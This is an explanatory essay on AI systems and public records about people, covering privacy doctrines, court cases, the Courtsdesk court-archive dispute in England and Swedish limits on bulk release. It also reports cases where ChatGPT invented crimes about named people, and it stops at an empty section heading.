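# How AI Systems Should Handle Public Records About People

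## What public records are and why their use can still do harm

A public record is a document or entry that a law requires or allows anyone, or a wide class of people, to inspect. Depending on the country, public records can include court judgments, property titles, company filings, registers of sex offenders and politicians' declarations of their assets. For most of their history, people had to visit an office to read them. AI systems that search the web and read documents can now do much of the work of finding and reading these records in seconds, and their developers have to decide which requests for facts about named people a model should answer. The law only partly settles that question, because a true and lawfully open fact can still do harm when someone combines it with other facts or repeats it in the wrong context.

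A tenant about to sign a lease might ask an AI assistant whether earlier tenants have sued the landlord over deposits. The answer is in court records that the tenant can legally see, and several months' rent may depend on it. The landlord's former partner might ask the same assistant for everything public about the landlord, including their address, lawsuits, divorce file, mortgage and company positions. Each item may be as public as the deposit case. The tenant's request is a lookup, which seeks a particular fact in a particular record for a purpose the record serves. The former partner is asking for a profile. Profiling here means assembling facts from several sources into an account of one person, or screening many people for a trait. European Union data protection law defines the word more narrowly.

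Real requests are often harder to sort. Daniel Solove, an American law professor, recounts one in *The Digital Person* (2004). A man in prison for murder used a state open-records law to get a former girlfriend's address. She was terrified because he had a temper and held a grudge against her. He said he was the father of her child and needed the address to file a paternity suit.

### Public by law, merely online, and leaked

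Information about a person becomes available in different ways, though people often call all of it "public". A court judgment is open because a legislature or a court decided that outsiders should be able to read it. Old forum posts and wedding photographs are online without any such decision, because someone put them there, perhaps for a small audience, and never took them down. Leaked information, such as a hospital file that a hacker has posted, is available only because somebody broke a law or a duty of confidence.

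These histories matter because the usual argument for repeating a public record is that the state has already weighed privacy against openness and chosen openness. The state made no such choice about the forum post, and it chose privacy for the hospital file. The phrase "publicly available" hides this difference. In *Dear Chatbots*, Justin Sherman (2026) of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, writes that AI companies use the phrase to claim a right to collect nearly anything on the open web, including government records, and he criticizes that claim.

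Confidential information also sometimes ends up in public view. In 1983 a Florida sheriff's department put a police report naming a rape victim in its open pressroom, although state law kept such names off the public record. A newspaper printed the name, and the resulting case, discussed below, reached the US Supreme Court. The Court treated the newspaper as having obtained the name lawfully. It left open whether a state may punish publication when the newspaper or its source got the information unlawfully.

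### What publicity is for

Open justice is the oldest reason for making records public. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, argued that although most private disputes are of no public concern, civil trials should be public because judges behave better when citizens can watch them. Public arrest records likewise guard against secret arrests. Solove reports the view that the Watergate scandal might have stayed hidden if the burglars' first bail hearing had been closed, because two reporters became suspicious when they saw expensive lawyers there.

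Openness also lets voters check the salaries, property, criminal records and past bankruptcies of officials and candidates. It helps strangers trust each other in business, because a buyer can trace the title to a house, a creditor can learn of a bankruptcy, and a litigant can find the person to sue. Records are also open for public safety, which is the reason for offender registries and for checks on job applicants, such as the driving record of a truck driver or the criminal history of a kindergarten worker.

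Each of these purposes justifies some details and not others. In one bankruptcy case, a man who prepared petitions for debtors objected to putting his Social Security number on documents that anyone could read. The court accepted that this exposed him to fraud but ruled against him because open records give creditors confidence. Solove thinks the court invoked transparency by reflex, and it is hard to see what a creditor gains from the preparer's number. He adds that statistics, or records with the names removed, would serve many of the purposes of openness. They would be enough for a study of how courts handle medical malpractice, but arrest records need names so that a family can find someone in police custody or a tenant can check a landlord.

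### Practical obscurity

The U.S. Supreme Court's *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989) is the leading judgment on why a collection of public facts can be more private than the individual facts. A CBS news correspondent and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press had used the Freedom of Information Act, the federal open-records law, to ask the FBI for the criminal records of four members of the Medico family. A state crime commission had described the family's company as a legitimate business dominated by organised crime figures, and the company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman.

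The FBI kept "rap sheets" on more than 24 million people, listing their arrests, charges, convictions and time in prison, as reported by police forces around the country. It refused the requests at first, then released the data on three of the Medicos after they died, leaving only Charles Medico's in dispute. The journalists asked only for entries about him that were already "matters of public record", and the government told them it had no record of any financial crime. The dispute was therefore about whether the FBI had to release a list of his other offences, if any, that anyone could already get by asking at the courthouses that held the records.

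The journalists argued that Medico's privacy interest in such a list was close to zero. All nine justices ruled against them. Justice Stevens, writing for the Court, saw a "vast difference" between records that a diligent search of courthouses, archives and police stations might turn up and "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information". The summary would destroy what the government's lawyers called the "practical obscurity" of the scattered originals.

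The Court reasoned that if the facts were freely available, the government would not have needed to spend money compiling them, and the journalists would not have needed to ask for them. It also noted that Congress had allowed rap sheets to go to particular recipients, such as banks and the nuclear industry, and that 47 of the 50 states restricted their own criminal-history summaries even though the events in them were public. Time mattered too, because people forget an old conviction, but the FBI's computer normally kept it until the person turned 80.

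The Court then asked whether a public interest justified the intrusion, and it defined that interest narrowly, as the statute's purpose of showing citizens what their government is doing. Medico's record would reveal something about Medico but nothing directly about the congressman or the Defense Department. The Court suggested asking the department for its contract files instead. The journalists' purpose made no difference, because every requester has the same rights under the statute. Whatever the FBI gave a reporter, it would also have to give an employer, a landlord, a lender or a suspicious neighbour. The Court therefore closed rap sheets on private citizens to all third parties as a category.

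Justice Blackmun agreed with the result but not with the blanket rule. He gave the example of a candidate for Congress whose rap sheet shows a conviction for tax fraud five years earlier. He argued that the candidate gave up any claim to hide the conviction when they ran for office.

The ruling interpreted only one exemption in a statute that governs what federal agencies must release. In a footnote, the Court distinguished that question from whether a person could sue for invasion of privacy and whether the Constitution protects such information. Courthouse files stayed as open as before. The ruling did not stop reporters from searching them diligently or companies from compiling their own national summaries, and data brokers (companies that collect personal data, often from public records, and sell it) have built a business on doing so.

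### Contextual integrity

Practical obscurity means that a record is hard to find, but the concept gives no test for when making the record easy to find is wrong. Helen Nissenbaum tries to supply one with her theory of contextual integrity. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) ties privacy to the norms of particular settings, so that information should move in ways that suit the setting it came from. The textbook *Bit by Bit* gives the example of patients who expect their doctor to share health records with another doctor but would object if the doctor sold the records to a marketing company. Someone new learns the same facts in both cases, so the objection is not about secrecy.

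The theory describes any movement of personal information by five parameters: the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information may be shared). UT Austin course slides give confidentiality and reciprocity as examples of transmission principles. Suppose a court has ordered the landlord to repay a deposit, and the judgment includes the landlord's home address. That judgment could be shared in two ways.

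| Parameter | A tenant visits the court office | A former partner asks an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The landlord | The landlord |
| Sender | The court's records office | The assistant, from a copy online |
| Recipient | A prospective tenant | A former partner |
| Type of information | A judgment about a deposit, with an address | The same judgment and address |
| Transmission principle | Open to anyone who asks for this case | Supplied with everything else about this person |

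Contextual integrity identifies changes in who passes the judgment on, who receives it and on what condition. The older division into public and private facts would miss these changes because it considers only the type of information. Contextual integrity also distinguishes between similar cases. If the former partner went to the court office and asked for that one file, the sender and the condition would be the ones the court intended, and only the recipient would be a concern.

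There is some evidence that people judge public records in this way. Kirsten Martin and Nissenbaum ran a survey in which respondents rated how appropriate various uses of information were. The researchers varied the recipient (a bank, an employer, a friend), the subject and the source (the person concerned, the government, a data broker). According to the abstract reproduced by The Living Library, the facts came from fields that government records commonly contain, such as voter registration, marital status, criminal standing and property ownership. *Contextual Integrity*, a set of lecture slides, summarizes the finding as showing that people do have privacy expectations about public records. A survey can establish that such expectations exist, but not whether they should prevail over a newspaper's or a creditor's interest.

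Critics raise two objections to the theory. The first is that norms are vague, and two people can describe the same setting differently. One might say a bankruptcy file is there for creditors, while another might say it is there for anyone curious about how the bankruptcy courts work. The second is that the theory seems conservative if it tests practices by whether they conform to established norms, since it would then condemn practices just because they are new and approve long-standing injustices. These objections remain despite the theory's success. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, a critique, calls it perhaps the dominant account of privacy among policy-minded scholars of law and computer science, and cites a review of computer scientists who discuss it that found uneven understanding but "no dissenters".

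Nissenbaum (2007) treats existing norms as a "starting place" for judging a new practice, so they do not settle the question alone. Her book *Privacy in Context* (2009) describes contextual integrity as a balance between norms and "both local and general values, ends, and purposes". Breaking an old norm is therefore a reason for concern, and the next step is to ask whether the new practice serves the setting's purposes, and wider moral and political values, better than the old practice did. Putting court judgments online might pass that test even though it breaks with custom.

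This answers the objection that the theory is conservative better than the objection that it is vague. Public records are an awkward case for the theory because their official norm is often that anyone may look, for any reason. The Supreme Court relied on that norm when it refused to consider why the journalists wanted Medico's file. To object to the former partner's request, one has to argue that "anyone may look" always carried an unstated limit, because looking took effort and few people made it. That is plausible, but it is an argument about the rule's purpose, and people who value openness can reasonably reply that the effort was a defect of paper records and that no legislature chose it.

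### Aggregation

Aggregation means joining separate facts about a person so that together they reveal more than each does alone. *Access and Aggregation* (Solove, 2002) made it central to the case against unlimited use of public records. A birth date, an address, a car, a divorce and a mortgage together make up what Solove calls a "digital biography", which can harm a person even if no entry in it is secret. He criticises the secrecy paradigm, his term for the assumption that a fact is either hidden and protected or exposed and free for any use. Courts that reason this way consider one item at a time, and so miss the combined effect. They have held that names and addresses are not intimate and that a teacher's salary is not embarrassing, which is reasonable for each fact on its own.

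Public records can lead to physical harm. A fan obsessed with the actress Rebecca Schaeffer killed her outside her home after a private investigator he hired got her address from California motor vehicle records. More often the harm is fraud, since identity thieves buy reports that brokers compile partly from public records. Legislatures passed open-records laws so that citizens could watch the government, but Solove describes how companies have gradually come to use these laws to collect information about citizens, which some companies sell back to the government.

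Solove would keep the records open but remove details such as Social Security numbers. He would let people use the rest for purposes that openness is meant to serve, and deny it to those who want to sell goods or compile dossiers. Commercial users see that as discrimination. Larson, a Minnesota lawyer who has represented data brokers, co-wrote a defense of commercial access to aggregated records in the *South Carolina Law Review*. Their side has a point that Solove's examples can obscure, because banks checking for fraud and landlords screening applicants are also commercial users, and both may have good reason to want several records at once.

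### The right to repeat what is public

The opposing view starts from the rule that anyone may repeat what is in a record once the state has opened it. The rule's main support in American law comes from cases about the names of rape victims, which many people would want the press to leave out.

In *Cox Broadcasting Corp. v. Cohn* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state may not punish the accurate publication of a name taken from court records that are open to inspection. A television reporter at a court hearing had asked the clerk for the indictments, found the name of the victim, a 17-year-old girl who had died, and broadcast it. Her father sued. The Court reasoned that most citizens cannot attend court and depend on the press to report what happens there. If the press could read records freely but had to pay damages whenever it repeated something offensive, it would censor itself,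 and the public would lose much that it ought to know. The Court said a state that wants to protect privacy should instead keep the fact out of public documents, because the privacy interest will "fade" once the fact is on the public record. Fourteen years later, in the Medico case, it quoted the same line to show that such an interest weakens but does not disappear.

*The Florida Star v. B. J. F.* (1989) tested the rule on harsher facts. A trainee at the *Florida Star*, a weekly newspaper, copied the report in the sheriff's pressroom, and the paper printed the victim's full name, against its own policy. Her attacker was still at large. A man telephoned her mother and threatened to rape her again, and she moved house, changed her number, and sought police protection and counselling. A jury awarded her $100,000, but the Supreme Court overturned the award by six votes to three. It held that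 a state may punish a newspaper for publishing truthful, lawfully obtained information about a matter of public significance only to serve an interest "of the highest order", and only by narrow means. The award failed that test because the government had released the name by mistake, liability followed automatically, and the statute covered the mass media but not malicious gossip.

The majority called its holding limited and refused to say that truthful publication is always protected. The dissenters thought even this limited holding went too far. Justice White argued that the state had tried to keep the name private, and that one clerical error should not have left the victim without a remedy.

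The judgment came three months after the Medico ruling and is in tension with it. In March the Court had found that gathering scattered facts into one accessible place changes what is at stake for privacy. In June it told Florida that "the mass scope of disclosure is not an acceptable surrogate for injury". The two rulings are compatible only because they apply at different times. A government may withhold a compilation before anyone has it, but it has very little power over what people do with the information once it is out.

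Solove's proposals depend on that gap. In a later case, the Court upheld a California law that required people requesting the addresses of arrested persons to declare that they would not use them to sell anything. This is a simple example of a law that restricts how records may be used. Solove admits that the line between conditions set before release and penalties imposed after it looks "rather tenuous". He defends it mainly as a compromise, because without it a state would have to either open a record for every use or close it altogether. The compromise does not affect copies that brokers already hold.

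Recent cases about home addresses have tested the rule that protects publishing true, lawfully obtained information. New Jersey passed Daniel's Law after a lawyer with a grudge found a federal judge's address online, went to the house and murdered her son. The law restricts publication of the addresses and telephone numbers of certain people who work in the justice system. In 2025 the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Charles Kratovil v. City of New Brunswick* showed that publishing a truth can be banned even if the publisher obtained it legally. First Amendment Watch notes that older judgments had led some people to believe otherwise. Kratovil wanted to report that an official lived hours away from the city he served, and to print the exact address. The court agreed that the address was true, lawfully obtained and relevant to a matter of public concern, but still upheld the ban on printing it.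 Kratovil could name the town, which gave readers nearly everything they needed to judge the official's conduct.

Other courts may not follow. In October 2026 a federal appeals court struck down West Virginia's version of the law, finding that it restricted speech because of its subject and made data brokers liable in too many circumstances (Smalley, 2026, *Court strikes down West Virginia law*). Another federal appeals court is considering a challenge to the New Jersey statute itself. Experts quoted by Law360 expect the court to strike it down because the state's justices have read it as allowing damages without proof of the publisher's state of mind. People-search companies, the data brokers that sell reports on named individuals, have also sued Connecticut over a law that lets people delete online profiles of themselves. The companies argue that these profiles, which are built from publicly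 available material, are speech. If they win, American law will protect compiled profiles as well as the individual facts in them.

These rulings limit what governments may forbid, but they don't require a company to have its model answer a question. *Cox* left the decision to "the judgment of those who decide what to publish", and the developer of an AI assistant makes much of that judgment in advance. The Court's worry about self-censorship applies to developers too, because a model that refuses to share anything that might embarrass someone will also refuse the tenant, the voter and the reporter.

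### What an AI system changes

Sherman compares a record in a filing cabinet with the same record on a data broker's website. To read the paper record, a person has to know roughly where the subject lives, go to a government building, complete the required steps and perhaps wait. Finding the subject's address through a broker takes a name, perhaps an approximate age, and a few dollars.

An AI assistant with web access cuts the effort further. In reply to one sentence, it can find a record the user didn't know existed, combine it with others, and summarize them in a paragraph. OpenAI's written rules for its models describe the risk of aggregation in similar terms. The summary can also hide errors in the records. The FBI's rap sheets, for example, were sometimes incomplete or wrong, and sometimes included information about other people with similar names. A clerk comparing two files might notice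 the mismatch, but someone reading only a fluent summary might not.

Cheaper and faster searches also help people with good reasons to look. Practical obscurity never protected everyone equally. It stopped people who lacked time or money, but not the man who paid an investigator to find Rebecca Schaeffer. A tenant who could not spend a day at the courthouse can now learn what a large property company's lawyers could always find out.

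An assistant also differs from a records office in that it may consider why someone wants a record. Under the Freedom of Information Act, the FBI had to treat a reporter and a suspicious neighbour alike. No such rule binds an AI developer, and users often reveal their purpose by how they ask. One might ask about a single deposit dispute, while another wants everything about a former partner. But an assistant usually cannot check whether a user's story is true. The prisoner who wanted his former girlfriend's address had a lawful reason to give, and it may have been true.

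## Court records in bulk: the Courtsdesk archive in England and Wales

An AI assistant that searches the web usually finds court records one at a time, but someone who holds a whole archive can search every case at once by name, charge or date. Courtsdesk, a small company, built such an archive for journalists from 2020, using data from the magistrates' courts, which hear most criminal cases in England and Wales. The government told the company to delete the archive after learning that an AI firm had handled some of the data, but later dropped the demand. Journalists still could not use the archive in late August 2026.

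### A news feed from the magistrates' courts

The archive drew on court lists, which show the cases due for a hearing, and registers, which give the charge, the outcome and the sentence. Anyone can look up a basic list, but the government wants only journalists to have the registers. Baroness Levitt, a justice minister, told the House of Lords that this is because journalists know the law of contempt, which limits what people may publish about court cases, and follow an agreed protocol on how to use the data (Hansard, 2026).

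Courtsdesk began a pilot in 2020 with HM Courts and Tribunals Service (HMCTS), the agency that runs the courts. In 2021 the lord chancellor, the cabinet minister responsible for justice, approved a project to test whether a national digital feed of court lists and registers would improve court reporting. *MoJ orders deletion of UK's largest court reporting archive*, in The Times, reports that more than 1,500 journalists at 39 media organisations used it, by the company's count. In a letter to the Ministry of Justice (MoJ), *Courtsdesk* (2026), the chair of the Justice Committee, a committee of MPs, reminded the ministry that it had judged the pilot a success.

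Courtsdesk linked hearings in the same case across different courts and made the whole collection searchable. Reporters at *The Times* used the collection to show that the government's electronic tagging system was failing, with violent offenders going untagged for months, which they could not have learned from any single file.

Without such a tool, reporters depend on the courts' own procedures. *What are they trying to hide?* (Parsonson, 2026) describes a system in which outsiders cannot search criminal cases even by the defendant's name. An MP who had once gone to prison admitted only to having pushed a girlfriend, and an investigative journalist wanted to know why he had been jailed. It took five months, a newspaper's legal team and an outside barrister to get the court's 50-word statement of reasons, which showed that he had repeatedly kicked her.

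### The order to delete

According to *Between a Rock and a Hard Case* (2026), a chronology by Courtsdesk's founder, Enda Leahy, the company sent HMCTS its report on the pilot in September 2024, and the courts minister, Sarah Sackman, approved a formal licence in July 2025. HMCTS began drafting the licence and asked for data protection documents. During this work, it raised a concern about a test feature that involved an AI firm. Leahy writes that on 19 November 2025, HMCTS told Courtsdesk to stop receiving data and to delete everything it held within a month.

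Courtsdesk prepared to ask a court to review the decision, and government lawyers extended the deadline to 9 February 2026. They also argued that the company had no contract or licence to enforce, because the pilot agreement had expired. Leahy found this hard to reconcile with the original notice, which had accused Courtsdesk of breaching that agreement. Leahy also said HMCTS had approved the company's continued work dozens of times since the agreement expired. But a legal challenge could have cost £150,000, plus the government's costs if the company lost, and Courtsdesk decided it could not take the risk.

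The dispute reached the House of Commons on 10 February, when Kieran Mullan, an opposition MP, put an urgent question to Sackman. According to Hansard, she told MPs that no official record was in danger, because the courts kept the originals and journalists could still ask HMCTS for the same information. HMCTS could provide the raw data, but it did not offer the links between hearings or the search function that Courtsdesk had built.

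On 18 February, the day before Courtsdesk planned to comply, government lawyers asked it to hold off. *Open Justice*, an account of the case by the law firm Wiggin, describes this as a withdrawal of the demand. Nine days later, in the written answer *Law Reporting*, Sackman (2026) confirmed that the archive still existed and said the ministry might restore the service if Courtsdesk showed that it would meet data protection requirements. In March the MP Katie Lam asked Sackman to promise that the government would not order deletion again. The reply, in Hansard's *Transparency in Court Proceedings* (2026), did not include that promise and referred to new licences that Courtsdesk and others could apply for. HMCTS opened applications in July, but at the end of August Parsonson reported that journalists still had no access.

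### What the AI firm did with the data

Sackman's main argument is that Courtsdesk shared data without permission. In another answer, *Courtsdesk* (Sackman, 2026), she wrote that the pilot agreement barred the company from passing data to anyone except journalists unless HMCTS agreed, and that the company never asked. She told the Commons that at least 700 individual cases had gone to the AI firm, potentially with the addresses and birth dates of defendants and victims. Her written answer of 27 February said without qualification that the details shared included full names, addresses and dates of birth. She conceded that the agreement, which she blamed on the previous government, had been "too informal, too baggy and too loose".

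Leahy says Courtsdesk hired the firm "to test an idea" and did not share the data with it in any ordinary sense. In The Journal's *UK's Ministry of Justice orders deletion of court reporting database*, Leahy describes written terms that allowed the firm to use the data only to provide services to Courtsdesk and barred it from passing the data on or training an AI model with it. Lord Jackson, an opposition peer who sided with Courtsdesk, added that the test ran in an encrypted, EU-hosted environment that erased itself every 24 hours.

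Parsonson said the test was meant to redact unnecessary information about victims from the records. If so, it had a protective purpose, although the AI system had to read victims' details to test whether it could remove them. Ministers never addressed that purpose in public. Sackman spoke of a company putting sensitive information "into an AI bot" and passing it to a firm "that will do who knows what with it", which is hard to reconcile with the contract terms Leahy describes. But Sackman had not seen those terms when the test took place. Levitt made the same complaint in the Lords, asking why Courtsdesk had not told the ministry about the test if there was nothing wrong with it.

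Lord Keen, speaking for the opposition, offered a legal defence. European data protection law, which Britain has largely kept, does not treat a contractor that processes data on a company's instructions as a third party. This is a good answer to the charge that Courtsdesk leaked data to an outsider, but it does little to answer the charge that Courtsdesk broke its agreement, because a promise to pass data only to journalists would also rule out passing it to contractors. Sackman told the Commons that the company had admitted the breach, and Mullan replied that the company denied ever admitting it.

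The ministry's own data protection staff concluded that the incident was not serious enough to report to the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, so no independent body had assessed the transfer. Leahy called this conclusion the most important fact in the case, and The Journal wrongly attributed it to the regulator. The ministers did not identify anyone harmed by the transfer.

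A second alleged breach received less attention but matters more for an archive. In a further answer, titled *Law Reporting*, Sackman (2026) wrote that Courtsdesk had agreed to hold court data for no more than six months. Courtsdesk had been collecting data since 2020 and held 4.8 million records. Six months of records can help reporters cover current cases, while a permanent archive also lets them study how the courts behave over years. But a permanent archive keeps a minor conviction searchable long after readers of the local paper would have forgotten it.

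### Unannounced hearings and inaccurate lists

Much of the case for the archive rests on statistics that Courtsdesk produced from it. The company says that courts heard 1.6 million criminal cases without giving the press advance notice. On one reading of its figures, half a million of these were heard at weekends. It also says that the number of cases listed was accurate on only 4.2 per cent of sitting days. Leahy adds that HMCTS failed to publish both a list and a register on 45 per cent of court days. Legal Cheek's *Blow for open justice* (2026) reports the further claim that two-thirds of courts regularly heard cases without telling journalists.

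Politicians misreported the second of these figures. Lam told the Commons that courts listed only 4.2 per cent of *cases* accurately, so that 24 out of every 25 were wrong. Another MP, Jess Brown-Fuller, attributed the figure to HMCTS. *The Times* reported that it came from Courtsdesk and counted days rather than cases. A day on which a court listed 40 cases and heard 41 would presumably count as inaccurate, even if all 40 entries were correct. The figure therefore shows that lists are rarely complete, but not how many individual entries are false.

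Courtsdesk also had a commercial interest in showing that the official service was poor. But the lord chancellor had approved the pilot partly to find out how well publication worked, and Sackman did not dispute the figure when Lam put it to her. Even half as many unannounced hearings would be a serious problem. A hearing can be legally open to the public without anyone outside the court knowing that it is taking place. The register is then a reporter's first chance to learn what happened, and without a searchable copy, the reporter may never find out.

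The reasoning in the Medico case suggests that losing Courtsdesk mattered more than ministers claimed. They argued that it changed little, because journalists could obtain everything from HMCTS by what Levitt called "a slightly more complicated method". But if compiling scattered records makes a real difference to the people named in them, it also makes a real difference to the reporters who need them.

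### Why a whole archive differs from one file

To read a single court file, a person must already know that the case exists. An archive makes the two forms of profiling possible. A user can search by name and find cases they had never heard of, or search by offence and list everyone convicted of it. If a court later corrects an entry or restricts access to it, the archive's copy stays the same unless someone updates it.

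Court documents reveal a good deal about people who are not on trial. The Swedish Supreme Court (2025) noted that criminal judgments contain information about victims and witnesses, and details of the alleged offence that readers can connect to particular individuals. A single judgment exposes the people in that case to whoever reads it, and a searchable collection also lets anyone look up a witness by name, perhaps years later and for reasons unrelated to the trial.

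Bulk access can also protect people. Judges sometimes forbid the press to identify a victim or a child, and later documents in the same case often omit the order. A reporter or an AI assistant that read only the most recent document could unknowingly name someone unlawfully. Courtsdesk linked each case's hearings, so a reporter looking at the latest one could see a restriction imposed months before. It identified 261,525 cases with such restrictions, and Leahy describes this record as the only searchable one of its kind.

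### Sweden's conditions on mass release

Swedish courts have had to decide whether the right to read any judgment includes a right to obtain all of them. Sweden's constitution gives everyone access to official documents, and courts generally released criminal judgments, even in large numbers, to anyone who asked. Companies that obtained a publishing certificate could then put the judgments into databases that had the same constitutional protection as newspapers. Under Swedish law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, did not apply where it conflicted with that protection.

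In February 2025 the Swedish Supreme Court ruled in two cases that this arrangement could not continue. In one, Siren, a news agency that gathers material for other media, had asked for a large number of judgments, indictments and case registers. The other, according to the court's summary, involved a company that provided information for background checks and did some journalism.

The reasoning depended on an unusual secrecy rule. Most secrecy rules protect a type of information, such as a medical diagnosis, but this one applies when a court can presume that the recipient will process personal data in breach of the GDPR. Sweden has had a similar provision since 1973, partly to stop people from creating new registers by extracting data from old ones. A court has to consider the rule only when there are concrete signs of a problem, such as a request for mass extraction. Someone who asks for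 a single judgment will normally still get it.

Swedish law exempted the databases from the GDPR, so the rule appeared not to apply. The Supreme Court held that the exemption itself was the problem, because the GDPR requires safeguards for data about criminal convictions. In the court's view, releasing judgments on a large scale into databases subject to almost no privacy rules would almost completely undermine those safeguards, even if the recipient was doing journalism.

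It let Siren have the documents on condition that neither the public nor Siren's paying customers could obtain individuals' names, personal identity numbers or addresses, either by reading the documents or by searching the database. The agency's own reporters could still see the names and write stories. In 2026 the Swedish Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to Qura, a legal database that had asked an appeal court for about two years of its judgments.

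Schjødt's *Court files and the shift towards privacy* (2025), a law firm's commentary, objects that the rulings put privacy above public access and will chill investigative journalism and academic research. This is a reasonable concern for small newsrooms. A local paper that relies on Siren can no longer use Siren's database to check whether a council candidate has a conviction, and must instead know which court to ask. For those customers, the ruling restores practical obscurity. A complete ban on release would have restricted journalism much more, though, since Siren can still report patterns it finds across thousands of cases.

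The Court of Justice of the European Union has since narrowed the scope for exemptions from the GDPR in *ND v Legal Newsdesk Sweden AB* (2026). The case concerned Lexbase, a Swedish website that charges for searches of people who have faced criminal proceedings. A man convicted in 2011 asked the site to remove his judgment, which stayed online until February 2024, and sued for 300,000 kronor. The court reasoned that member states may create exemptions in the name of free expression only for journalism and for academic, artistic or literary work. A publishing certificate cannot add to these categories, so a database like Lexbase has to show that its work falls within one of them.

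European law also considers why someone requests a record, which the US Supreme Court refused to do in the Medico case. In cases from Latvia and Finland, the Court of Justice ruled that authorities may not release drivers' penalty points or criminal convictions to people who have not shown a specific interest in obtaining them. The Swedish judges relied on these rulings. An assistant that asks users why they want someone's convictions would be doing what European authorities must do.

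### Licences for machine reading

The British government responded to the Courtsdesk dispute by requiring anyone who wants to perform "computational analysis" on HMCTS court lists to apply for a licence. HMCTS (2026) set out the rule in guidance it published in July, and the term covers processing in bulk, at a scale that requires a machine. A person who reads the lists by hand needs no licence, however many they read. The National Archives, which publishes court judgments, has a similar rule. Its *When you need permission* allows people to read judgments, search for them and download them one at a time, but requires a licence for text mining or for training an AI system on them.

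The line is easy to apply and covers the main danger, since few people would read a million registers by hand to build a list of offenders. It fits AI assistants less well. When an assistant opens one judgment at a user's request, a machine is doing what a person may do freely. But if a million users each ask about a different person, the assistant handles as many cases as a bulk processor would, although no user asked for bulk processing.

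The new licence is free, and a panel chaired by a judge reviews applications. According to a summary of the Justice Committee's *Correspondence from Sarah Sackman KC MP, Minister for Courts and Legal Services* (2026), the safeguards include a limit on how long companies may keep data and bans on letting search engines index it and on sharing it with large language models. The last ban seems to rule out the kind of test that started the dispute, even a test of redaction. A narrower rule could have let a model process the data inside a secure system while forbidding the model's developer to keep the data or learn from it.

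The scheme protects judges as well as defendants. According to Law Gazette, its guidance treats profiling individuals, such as judges, as high risk, so a company can get only a one-year experimental licence and may not release the results to customers or the public. France went further in 2019 and banned using judges' decisions to profile them. Judges have a weaker claim to privacy here than witnesses do, because their decisions are exercises of public power, and open courts exist so that citizens can watch them. Caution is still warranted, because a table showing that one judge sends more burglars to prison than another may reflect only the cases each was given, and litigants might use it to seek out a lenient court. These risks are a reason to require careful statistics, but a ban prevents careful analysis too.

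### What an assistant with the archive could answer

Suppose a court service allowed an AI assistant to search an archive like Courtsdesk's. A reporter might ask how many defendants waited more than a month for an electronic tag, and which courts had the longest delays. The assistant could answer with counts and case references, and give names for the cases the reporter decided to pursue. It should check every hearing in a case for reporting restrictions before naming anyone. It should also say where the archive has gaps, because a court that published no register on a given day will otherwise appear to have held no hearings.

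The assistant could not tell from the conversation whether the user was a reporter, but the court service can check this beforehand. Its online portal already gives fuller lists to journalists and lawyers whose identity it has verified, and an assistant could use the same accounts.

A litigant would mostly need single facts, such as the date of the next hearing, the outcome of the last one, or whether the court has restricted reporting of the case. Many of these are on the public lists. A tenant who wants to know whether a landlord has kept other people's deposits would find nothing useful in this archive, because it covers criminal cases and those disputes go to the civil courts. The assistant should explain this, rather than reply that the landlord has a clean record or offer a driving conviction that came up under the same name.

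An employer who enters an applicant's name is asking for the search that the archive's safeguards exist to prevent. The government released the registers for reporting, and an employer is neither a journalist nor bound by the journalists' protocol. The answer could also be wrong without the employer noticing, since a higher court may have overturned a conviction that still appears in the magistrates' register. The Swedish law firm Setterwalls (2025) expects the rulings in Sweden to make background checks harder for employers there. An assistant could decline the name search and explain how to request an official criminal record check, where the law limits what an employer may see.

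## Criminal and company records that automated systems got wrong

A search of court records by name may turn up a conviction that was overturned or one that belongs to somebody else. A language model can also describe a crime that appears in no record. The table separates four kinds of error because a check that catches one can miss the others.

| Error | What goes wrong | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|
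| Invention | The case does not exist | Looking for the record |
| Role confusion | A reporter, witness or victim appears as the defendant | Reading who did what in the record |
| Mistaken identity | The record concerns someone with the same or a similar name | Comparing birth dates, addresses or register numbers |
| Stale record | A court has since acquitted the person, changed the result on appeal, or expunged the record (erased or sealed it) | Looking for later decisions |

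### An invented lawsuit and an invented murder

Mark Walters hosts an American radio show about gun rights. According to a filing in Georgia's Gwinnett County Superior Court (2025), a journalist named Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT on 3 May 2023 to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights organisation. The law professor Goldman recounts in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that ChatGPT wrongly said Walters was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters also alleged that ChatGPT produced a fake legal complaint naming him as the defendant.

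The real lawsuit was newer than the model's training data, so the model probably generated text typical of complaints about an organisation's money. Walters was a media spokesman for the foundation, which may be why his name came up.

Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, found the answer suspicious and knew within 90 minutes that it was false. Walters sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 the judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She held that a reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, that Walters had no evidence of negligence or malice, and that he had admitted suffering no loss.

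Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, has never held public office or faced a criminal charge. noyb's *Complaint* (2025), which the Vienna-based privacy group filed with Norway's data protection authority, describes the answer he got when he asked ChatGPT who he was. The answer said he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to murder the third, and was serving 21 years, Norway's maximum sentence. It also said the case had shocked the nation.

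Some of the details were true. Holmen comes from Trondheim, where the answer placed the crime, and he has three sons, two of them with an age gap close to the one in the story. These details would make the story more convincing to anyone who knew him, though some may be coincidence, since Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities. The model probably produced the murders because the question asked who he was. Most texts that explain who somebody is are about people in the news, so a model that predicts likely words may invent a reason for a private person to be famous.

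noyb says OpenAI sent Holmen a template reply when he complained. OpenAI's public response was that the case concerned an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since updated its models. noyb accepts that newer versions, which can search the web, may be less likely to repeat the story. It nevertheless asked the regulator to make OpenAI delete the output and adjust the model, and suggested a fine. Its claim rests on the GDPR's accuracy principle, under which a company must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate personal data.

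An assistant that mentioned convictions only when it could open a document reporting them would have avoided both accusations. That rule would not have been enough to protect Martin Bernklau, because the crimes were real and his byline was on the articles about them.

### The reporter who became the offender

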